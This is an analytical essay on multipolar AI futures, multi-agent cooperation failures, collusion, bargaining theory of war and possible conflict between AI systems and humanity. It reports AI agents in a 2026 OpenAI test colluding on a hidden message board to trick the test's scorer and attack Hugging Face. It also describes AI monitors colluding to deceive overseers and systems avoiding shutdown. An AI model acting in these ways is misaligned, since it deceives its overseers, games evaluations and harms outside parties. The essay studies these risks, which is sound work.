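Other scenarios deliberately cover both unipolar and multipolar futures. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios, each with two endings. They vary in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or several control its development. CFG chose them partly to provoke thought and to let policymakers test their plans, so the share of the ten endings in which power concentrates isn't evidence of how likely concentration is. In one ending, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. Whether that world is unipolar depends on whether the firms act together.

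### Why the numbers are hard to combine

If a funder subtracts each figure from 100% to get p, the probability of a multipolar outcome, the Manifold market gives 0.36, the Metaculus singleton question 0.67 and the company question 0.94. In the earlier expected-loss example, misalignment and multi-agent failure accounted for equal losses at p = 0.79 if the chance of catastrophe among well-aligned rivals was 0.2, and at about 0.46 if it was 0.5. The three forecasts fall on both sides of each break-even point, so the ranking of the two risks depends on which forecast the funder uses.

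The date matters as much as the choice of actor. *Paths to singleton*, a conceptual map of possible outcomes, holds that a singleton would very probably be stable, while a multipolar world could either persist or turn into a singleton. If singletons last, the probability that one exists can only rise as the forecast looks further ahead. Suppose a multipolar world has a 10% chance of becoming a singleton in each decade, and singletons never end. The chance of a singleton is then 10% after one decade, 41% after five and 65% after ten. Someone who believed this could agree with Bostrom about the long run and still be 90% confident of a multipolar transition. A respondent who has to give one number might choose the short-run figure, the long-run figure or something in between.

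A treaty could also affect whether an outcome counts as unipolar. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the point where people could no longer stop it. He imagines each country monitoring the other's data centres and both limiting training to an agreed rate. If neither could break the agreement, the body enforcing it might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition. It would not count as one on Metaculus, because no AI system would be producing half of world output. Someone who shares Alexander's estimate could therefore change their probability of a unipolar outcome by up to 40 percentage points, depending on how they classify this case.

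Forecasting questions about AI are often ambiguous. Pfau guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten percentage points. In the singleton question, the phrase "the single most powerful AI system" is an obvious candidate for ambiguity. If a company sells a million copies of a model and customers adapt each one, it is unclear how many systems there are.

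The incentives to correct a bad forecast are weak too. Metaculus will not resolve the singleton question until 2050. On Manifold, someone who believed the probability was 33% could buy a No share for 36% of its possible payout and expect to get back 67% of that payout. If the market took 15 years to resolve, the expected return would be about 4% a year in play money, which a trader might reasonably ignore. People also have little reason to bet that a superintelligence will take over and kill everyone, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

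The singleton question has drawn few forecasters compared with other questions about advanced AI. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* (2020), which asks whether the arrival of AI radically smarter than humans will go well, had 451 forecasters by October 2025, nearly eight times as many. The singleton figure is weak evidence that forecasters consider both outcomes possible, and it cannot support a choice between, say, 0.6 and 0.75 for p.

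### Takeoff speed and changes in 2026

Yudkowsky's forecast depends heavily on a fast takeoff, and Christiano's and Millidge's doubts about a single winner depend on a slow one. Bostrom's long-run forecast hardly depends on takeoff speed. The Metaculus singleton question assumes very fast economic growth but allows several developers to share in it.

A takeoff forecast can therefore roughly indicate whether to expect a unipolar or multipolar outcome. Alexander publishes no probability for a single winner, but in *My AI Opinions* he estimates how long AI will take to go from doing 90% of knowledge work to clearly surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year and a 50% chance that it takes less than four. The leading company has recently been about seven weeks ahead on public tests. If takeoff lasted a year and the runner-up followed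 the same path, it would be nearly seven-eighths of the way through when the leader finished. A Chinese project seven months behind, which is the average American lead, would be less than halfway through. On these estimates, even a fairly fast takeoff gives more reason to expect one dominant country than one dominant company.

Companies automated more of their AI research in 2026, which should make a fast takeoff somewhat more likely. All the website forecasts above date from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show how people responded to this change. The 2026 writings, including Millidge's January essay, don't suggest a general shift towards expecting a single winner. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, June 2026) asked EA Forum readers whether competition in multipolar worlds would destroy most of their value, but not how likely such worlds were.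 One respondent, Dawn Drescher, referred in passing to "the multipolar world we're steering towards".

In Alexander's most likely scenario, superintelligence appears first in AI companies in the late 2030s and then spreads very quickly. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. He doesn't know whether self-improvement will stall for lack of computing power or accelerate almost without limit, and he doubts that anyone else does. None of these three writers gives earlier and later estimates of polarity that would show a change of mind.

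A change in takeoff forecasts might affect the probability of a multipolar transition less than expected. Suppose someone gives a multipolar transition a 30% chance in a fast takeoff and an 80% chance in a slow one. If progress in 2026 raised their probability of a fast takeoff from 25% to 50%, their overall probability of a multipolar transition would fall from about 68% to 55%. This drop is less than half the difference between the Metaculus and Manifold figures.

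## What can go wrong among AI systems that serve rival principals?

AI systems that do exactly what their principals want can still leave all of those principals worse off. A simple example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose two companies have informally agreed to spend a year testing a risky product before they sell it. Each company lets an AI agent that pursues only that company's profit decide when to start sales. An agent cooperates by keeping the agreement and defects by starting sales early. The table gives the profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

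| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent cooperates, A's agent earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B's agent defects, A's agent earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both agents defect, and the companies earn 2 in total instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated. Neither agent is misaligned, and making them more loyal or better at calculating payoffs would not help.

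Both companies could do better with less loyal agents. If both agents cared about the companies' combined profit, they would cooperate and each company would earn 3. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other agent cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. But choosing an agent is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. Neither company has a reason to switch to such an agent on its own, since it would earn nothing against a rival whose agent was still loyal.

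An enforceable contract would solve the problem. With a fine of 2.5 for selling early, an agent would earn 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 0 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting if the other defects, so both would cooperate. Repeated dealings can have the same effect. If each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, an agent that defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of another round is always above one half.

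### Control and cooperation in delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) covers the general case, in which each principal hands all its decisions to one agent. It distinguishes a control problem, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from a cooperation problem, where the agents reach a poor outcome together. Either problem can come from the agents' preferences or from their abilities, so the paper defines four measures, each from 0 to 1. The last column applies these measures to the two companies, using the versions from the paper's experiments.

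| Measure | What it compares | Value for the two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | 1 |
| Individual capability | What an agent achieves with the best it could do, given the others' choices | 1 |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the welfare of the whole group | 0.08 |
| Collective capability | The group's welfare with the best available, starting from the worst equilibrium | 0 |

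An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Sourbut and colleagues compare two sets of preferences by rescaling the payoffs, so that only their pattern matters, and measuring the distance between them. Individual alignment is 1 if an agent's preferences match its principal's exactly and 0 if they are the exact opposite. The collective alignment of 0.08 is close to 0, the value for a game in which one company's gain is always the other's loss.

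The paper's main result limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available:

Loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term covers misalignment. In it, n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, mᵢ is the size of its principal's stakes, and K depends on how one measures distance. The bracket covers mistakes and failed cooperation. In it, w* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, wₑ is the worst average they might get if they make mistakes, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R is a remainder that can be zero if this conversion is the same for everyone.

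For the two companies, the misalignment term is zero and the agents make no mistakes. The best average is 3 and the equilibrium average is 1, so the loss can be at most 2, which is exactly what the companies lose on average. If the agents could commit to a coin toss that decides whether both cooperate or both defect, their collective capability would be 0.5 and the expected loss would be 1.

If each agent's alignment fell to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the limit would rise by about 1.5, to 3.5. But the companies' average profit can't fall below 1 in this game, so they can't lose more than 2. The formula shows which problems can add to the loss, but it can greatly overstate how much they add.

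The two problems can also interact. In an example from the paper, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coast road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the coast road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers its value to each by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Both take the motorway and get 3 each, though they would average 4 if they split up. Suppose one passenger prefers the coast road, but their car has the wrong preferences and takes the motorway. That passenger gets the wrong route, and the other sits in traffic that an aligned car would have avoided. Better alignment would remove this congestion, but it would not help the two companies.

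Perfect control of the agents doesn't limit how much the companies can lose when the agents fail to cooperate. Suppose each company earned 99 if both agents cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one agent defected, its company would earn 100 and the other would earn nothing. Both agents would still defect, and each company would earn 98 less than if both had cooperated.

Similar preferences don't always prevent bad outcomes either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players agree about most outcomes, and their collective alignment is about 0.91. But each wants to name a number just below the other's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, although they could have had 100 each.

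Small mistakes can add up too. If a task needs a hundred agents and each independently fails 1% of the time, they will all succeed only 37% of the time. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, mistakes, however small, can turn an ideal outcome into nearly the worst one. Even perfect agents may divide the benefits badly. If one agent treats its user's mild wish as a desperate need, a group of agents that maximises total satisfaction will give that user too much.

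To test the formula, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games at every step. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment made more difference than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the limit on the loss became less precise. Because the payoffs were random, the results are weak evidence of how often real agents would face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

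In a second experiment, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the four measures from observed play. They could infer alignment much more easily than capability, because an observer rarely sees what the agents could have achieved by acting differently. Testing agents separately also doesn't show how well they will do together. A company could therefore test its agent thoroughly before release and still not know how it will behave towards a competitor's agent.

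### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. For example, drivers are safe if they all drive on the left or all on the right, but not if each picks a side independently.

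To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different rules for letting an emergency vehicle pass. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. Although both had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result is hardly surprising, since the training gave them incompatible habits and they had to act without first agreeing on a rule. It matters mainly for split-second decisions and for systems whose developers don't realise that they follow different conventions.

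In this classification, conflict means any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another, so it covers much more than war. The two companies that sold early are in conflict, and so are fishing fleets that empty a shared lake. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. They can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one of them takes 15 instead, the stock falls to 90 tonnes after a month, 70 after two and 30 after three, and in the fourth month there isn't enough for everyone. If the others respond by taking more themselves, the fish run out sooner.

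The GovSim benchmark tests language models on such problems, using scenarios about a fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that when Piatti and colleagues ran it on 15 models in 2024, even the best sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases. Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. Both studies were simulations with models that are now old, and a model playing a general may partly be imitating the fiction and history in its training data. The fishing result is harder to dismiss because the agents had an obvious shared interest in preserving the fish stock.

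Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Hammond and colleagues' main example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In places with only two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, which would turn a margin of 10 cents a litre into nearly 13. Such algorithms can collude without exchanging messages. If a rival matches every price cut within minutes, a cut wins few customers, and an algorithm that learns from experience will stop cutting prices.

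The petrol algorithms benefited their principals, the stations, at drivers' expense, so the stations had no reason to correct the problem, as they would have if the software had lost them money. Collusion can also harm the principal, because safety methods that use one AI system to check another's work fail if the two systems secretly help each other.

Similarity between agents can encourage both wanted and unwanted cooperation. Suppose both companies in the Prisoner's Dilemma rent the same AI model, and each copy assigns probability q to the other making the same choice. Its expected payoff is 3q if it cooperates and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, if it defects. By this reasoning, it should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. But if agents reason this way, copies of one model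 might keep a useful agreement between rivals or collude against the people who run them.

### Competition that pushes people out

Failure can also happen more slowly, without any single bad decision. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagines companies adopting AI management software because those that don't are falling behind. The automated companies form a network he calls the production web, trading mostly with one another until they need nothing from companies run by people. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing any harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

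Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, regulators demand more detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because companies that automate more outcompete the rest, so Critch wants people to reduce the pressure to compete as well as align particular systems.

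In the fastest version, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories and agree to divide the planet between them to avoid a war. People lose everything even though the organisations cooperate, so work that only helps AI systems cooperate could fail if their agreements leave people out.

Christiano objected that the scenario depends on AI systems failing their own principals. He argued that an aligned company would automate and trade just as quickly, but spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If its chief executive were an aligned AI system, it would warn the board about the likely outcome. If food or oxygen became scarce, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they worked to build factories.

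He also thought competition alone was too weak to force people out. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and one person saved 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would only halve while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. People could therefore spend a few per cent of a rapidly growing economy on their own welfare without losing most of their influence.

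Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. He described a company whose board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that it will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop together. Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants.

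The boards face a Prisoner's Dilemma whether or not one calls the AI systems aligned. A board cooperates by keeping its meetings and defects by dropping them. How much the boards lose depends on the systems. If a system still does roughly what the board wants after a year without a meeting, dropping the meetings does little harm. If it drifts badly within a month, the competition could be disastrous. Christiano is right that the story as written needs misaligned systems, since Critch says the companies' real objectives are opaque results of training for productivity. Critch's reply explains why boards might knowingly let such systems run. Solving either the misalignment or the boards' dilemma would make the story much less likely.

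Another participant in the discussion argued that governments would step in because honest AI advisers would tell leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. By the participant's 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had about two-fifths of the world economy, so a few governments could force a slowdown without persuading every company. Critch was unconvinced because he thought the change might come in steps too small to alarm anyone, with each country copying its rival's slightly more automated businesses. He estimated at least a 10% chance that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

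War is a clearer example of failure without misalignment. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems that detect attacks and retaliate automatically, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The war also happens in a version where people make the final decision, because they have instructions to retaliate and the system misinforms them. Someone in the discussion suggested a variant in which honest but overconfident AI advisers persuade leaders to threaten retaliation. Critics replied that a system good enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the danger. Leaders might still trust a system too early if it had performed well at other tasks.

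In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the broader argument that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system plans a takeover. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work and take part. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools and hospitals, even if its leaders care little about the public. That reason disappears if AI systems do most of the work and their owners pay most of the taxes. People who lose influence in one area also find it harder to keep it in others, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

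Christiano's objection applies only partly to this argument. If every AI system serves its owner, the owners keep their power, while people who own little lose theirs. Better alignment between the systems and their owners wouldn't prevent that loss. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the systems stopped serving their owners, or if competition pushed the owners into giving up powers they couldn't take back.

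### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also cooperate against the wishes of a principal they share. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

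Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents mainly used the board to help one another cheat on the test. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators read, and the investigation didn't cover the company's safeguards.

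The agents also divided up the work. One set up the board, then passed its results to another that had the same task but a larger computing budget. This second agent directed much of the research into cheating. Others deliberately ended their own attempts to gain information for the rest, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do. Nearly all the activity came from a single internal model, so most of the agents were probably copies of one another. This may have made cooperation easier, though the investigation didn't test whether a more varied group would have behaved differently.

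This was collusion by Hammond and colleagues' definitions, because the agents cooperated when people wanted them to work separately. But it wasn't the kind of multi-agent failure that can happen even when each system serves its principal. OpenAI didn't want any of its agents to cheat or attack another company, so properly aligned agents would not have joined the attack. Misalignment was the underlying problem, and cooperation made it much worse. One agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. If the agents had been unable to communicate, each would have had to find its own method. The attack went ahead even though about 500 of the agents on the board didn't join it.

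The incident also didn't depend on competition between developers. A company that had beaten all its rivals and ran its affairs through thousands of copies of one model could have the same problem on a larger scale. Collusion like that at OpenAI needs misaligned agents, so it would count towards the misalignment loss in the earlier expected-loss example, although isolating agents from one another or detecting their secret messages might help prevent it.

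## Would highly capable AI systems cooperate without dedicated research?

Conflict uses up resources that two sides could have divided, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. People often miss such deals because they can't trust each other or because they misjudge each other's strength. Superintelligent systems might have neither problem. They could agree on a split, bind themselves to it and hand everything over to a new system whose goal combines theirs. A world that began with several AI powers would then end up with one, and most research on conflict between AI systems would address a problem that the systems would solve themselves.

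Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, suggested an early version of this in *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared AI systems to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make managers and staff serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, since they could build a third system to pursue their combined goals. If one controlled 60% of their resources and the other 40%, for example, the new system could weight their goals 60 to 40. They wouldn't need to trust each other much, because they could build the new system at a site they both monitored and transfer 1% of their resources at a time, so that neither could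 gain much by cheating at any step.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. He imagines people using one AI system to check microscopic machines designed by another. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. People hope the two will keep each other honest, but the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, both systems gain by deceiving people. Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares has made similar arguments.

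### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard bargaining theory of war in 1995. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a pie worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. Each prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.4, so both prefer a deal to war if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6.

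More generally, if A wins with probability w and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer a deal that gives A a share x if:

w − c_A < x < w + c_B

The width of this range is the total cost of war, which is 0.2 in the example. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. Advanced AI could widen the range by making war more destructive, or narrow it by making war less destructive. If a cyberattack could settle the dispute at a cost of 0.01 to each side, the two sides would have to agree on a split between 0.49 and 0.51.

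### Why rational agents still fight

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions that must hold for research on conflict between AGIs to be useful. One is that AGIs capable of fighting a costly war might fail to avoid it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's part of the series on the causes of war, builds on Fearon's explanations of war and assumes fully rational agents.

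Rational agents can fight because one of them has private information. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak. A strong B would win half the time, so fighting is worth 0.4 to it. A weak B would win only 20% of the time, so fighting is worth 0.1. A can offer slightly more than 0.4, which B will accept whether it is strong or weak, and keep almost 0.6. Or it can offer slightly more than 0.1, which only a weak B will accept. If A thinks B is 70% likely to be weak, the low offer is worth about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 to A, which is more than 0.6. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war.

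An inability to commit can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource that yields 1 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining yield, and each side loses 1 from the fighting. A has an even chance of winning today, so attacking now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to A. After a year, B's growing power will reduce A's chance to 10%. Fighting over the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 to A, so B would no longer need to offer it anything. If A waits, it can get at most the first year's 1, so it attacks now. Both would do better if B could commit to giving A half the yield every year.

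Some stakes are hard to divide, such as a holy site that two countries claim. The countries could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 0.5 to each instead of 0.4. But the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result. Indivisible stakes therefore cause little trouble for agents that can make binding commitments.

### Would advanced AI remove these causes?

AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and intend. Clifton suggests that an AGI could let a rival inspect a copy of it until the rival understood the AGI's commitments. In the example of private information, a strong B could prove its strength and get the higher offer. A could then infer that any B that offered no proof was weak, so weak agents would gain little by hiding their weakness.

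Disclosure is riskier if it also reveals a weakness the rival could exploit. The agents could instead let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the agents need for a deal. Clifton says that if agents can make binding agreements and disclose information on condition that the other side won't misuse it, an efficient outcome is always available.

Access to a rival's source code could also solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot, a program studied in game theory, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, and a program that always defects can't exploit either of them. FairBot is short enough to analyse, but the behaviour of today's AI systems depends on billions of numbers set during training, and reading them doesn't show what a system will do. A rival could also show one system and run another, so verification might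 also require access to its data centres.

Clifton doubts that AGIs will have good ways to disclose information early enough. A company that is seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead if it spent two months making its system more transparent. AI systems may also become able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings. Early AGIs might then be hardly better than people at avoiding war. Even very advanced systems could be too complex to verify if the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations of them that take a lot of computing power.

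So the merging argument is more convincing about mature superintelligences than about the first powerful systems. Today's AI systems can't merge their goals in the way that Dai describes, and their ability to cooperate will probably improve gradually. A war during that period could prevent a later agreement to merge.

Partial progress could even make conflict worse. Clifton points out that an agent with more credible commitments may make and carry out more threats before commitments are good enough to prevent war. Some agents may also mind war less than the simple model assumes. Suppose a training contest rewards two systems only for beating each other, so that each cares only about the gap between their scores. The gap is zero after an even split and also after a war that harms both equally, so neither system would give up anything to avoid the war.

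### Commitment races and different ideas of fairness

Knowing that every split between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war doesn't tell two agents which split to choose. Suppose each agent, without seeing the other's choice, either stays flexible or commits to fighting unless it gets 0.58. Two flexible agents share the pie equally, and a flexible agent gives a committed one 0.58. The table shows the payoffs, with A's first.

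| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| A commits | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A does better by committing if it thinks B is less than 80% likely to commit. In one equilibrium, each agent commits with probability 0.8, and war breaks out 64% of the time. The usual remedies don't help because the agents already know each other's strength and can bind themselves perfectly, and this ability to commit is what causes the war.

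If A could commit first and prove it, B would do best to stay flexible and accept 0.42. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit first. This commitment race rewards agents for binding themselves before they have thought carefully about their rival. If both hurry, each may commit before it learns what the other has done.

Agents can also make incompatible demands because they disagree about what is fair. A might think its larger contribution entitles it to 0.58, while B insists on equal shares. Yudkowsky has proposed that an agent should sometimes accept a split it considers unfair, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by demanding it. Here, B would accept A's demand up to about 56% of the time, so A would average no more than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. This stops A from exploiting B, but if A sincerely believes in its larger share and won't give way, they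 still fight at least 44% of the time.

Clifton describes ways to limit the damage. Agents could commit in advance to a fallback procedure for cases where their demands clash. Or a developer could give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. An opponent could then make the harmless threat instead, and would do no real harm by carrying it out. These methods work only if the agents adopt them before making incompatible commitments, so a capable system could find them too late.

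### War between AI systems and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and misaligned AI systems of roughly human-level power. In his example, each side has an even chance of winning, and war destroys 20% of what they are fighting over. Each side therefore expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, which again leaves a bargaining range of 0.4 to 0.6. More generally, if A wins with probability w and war destroys a share d, the bargaining range for A's share is w(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d). Goldstein's printed formula omits the first "1 −" from the upper limit, which would shrink the range in his example to a single point.

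He thinks AI systems and people are unusually likely to disagree about who would win, because nobody has fought such a war before and test scores don't translate into chances of military victory. People may also refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent, which would make them too confident to bargain. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70% and people put it at 40%. If war would cost each side 10% of what is at stake, the AI side will demand at least 60% and people will concede at most 50%, so they can't reach a deal.

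Rapid improvement in AI creates the same problem as B's growing power in the ten-year example. People might attack while they can still win, and AI systems that expected this might strike first. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. AI systems would be stronger at the next negotiation if they won a right to improve themselves, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch.

Goldstein also expects such a war to be hard to limit. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Human enemies often coordinate on obvious limits, such as a border or a ban on poison gas. AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own,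 so it is unclear what they would get in return for sparing human ones.

Many of these obstacles would be smaller between two similar AI systems, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that they would find it easier to make deals with one another than with people. One of Goldstein's remedies is to build AI systems with varied architectures so that they find it harder to unite against humanity. But systems that think very differently might also misjudge one another's strength and be more likely to fight among themselves.

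### Would people benefit from a bargain between AI systems?

AI systems might avoid fighting one another and still leave people with nothing. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, and thinks the obvious equilibrium is for them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity. People couldn't take part in the agreement because they can't reliably predict what a superintelligence's code will do. They would also have little bargaining power. If people had a 5% chance of defeating the coalition, and fighting meant losing a tenth of what victory was worth, they would expect to lose more than they gained from a war, so the coalition would have no need to offer them anything to prevent one. Rival European powers reached a similar agreement in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, when they set rules for claiming African territory without any African ruler taking part.

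Hanson hoped that people could live among far more capable machines much as retired people live among workers, under laws that protect everyone's property. Dai's later essay *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that systems able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also sees a disadvantage for safer systems. An AI system that lets people shut it down or change its goals might be left out when other systems merge, because people could later undo its side of the deal.

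Thompson (2025) is more hopeful and uses a simple economic model to argue that even a misaligned superintelligence would often refrain from taking everything. If people can move to a rival system's territory, competition limits how much each system can take from them. If a single system rules everyone, it has a stake in what people produce, because taxing them 40 units a year for three years brings in more than seizing 100 units of wealth once. A system with no long-term stake might still trade with people who could withhold their future output.

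Thompson's argument depends on people producing something that AI systems want and can't easily make for themselves. A merger would also leave people with no rival to flee to. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), which responds to Yudkowsky, similarly argues that the checks and balances in the US constitution work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. But it also cites cats as a weaker group that does well, since they have trained people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. Cats benefit because people like them, and a misaligned AI system might not like people.

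People's prospects are better if some of the systems serve them. If ten equally powerful systems merged and one was aligned with humanity, the combined goal might give human values a tenth of the weight, which could be worth a great deal if the future is very large. But developers often use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could leave all ten misaligned.

Loyal systems could also inherit their principals' conflicts. Goedecke, a blogger, argues that if AI agents have no interests of their own, the people who write their instructions stay in control and can still fall into the usual traps of competition. Goedecke also thinks current language models cooperate only when it helps with their own task. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are a partial counterexample, because some of them abandoned their own attempts in order to help the others. However, those agents were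 misaligned and mostly copies of one model. Neither Goedecke's observation nor the incident is much evidence of how loyal agents of two rival governments would behave.

### Could aligned AI systems do the research later?

If alignment succeeds, developers may have AI assistants that are far better than people at game theory. A problem that would take human researchers ten years might take the assistants a month, so it could make sense to work on alignment now and leave cooperation research to them.

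This plan fails if someone makes a disastrous commitment before the assistants have finished. The aim is to put early teams of people and aligned AI systems in a "basin of attraction of good bargaining", a starting point good enough for them to keep improving without locking in a catastrophic commitment. Clifton does not think people need to solve every difficult problem in bargaining first. One practical step would be a manual for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI system.

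Suppose there is a 10% chance that an early commitment will lead to catastrophe before the assistants can help, and that research done now could prevent a quarter of those catastrophes. That research would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, however good the assistants' later work was. If the chance were only 0.1%, leaving the research to the assistants would add very little risk.

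Some other early choices would be hard to reverse. A system trained in contests that reward harming its rivals may keep that tendency and resist attempts to remove it. Governments might need years to agree on inspections of one another's data centres, even if an AI system could draft the treaty within hours.

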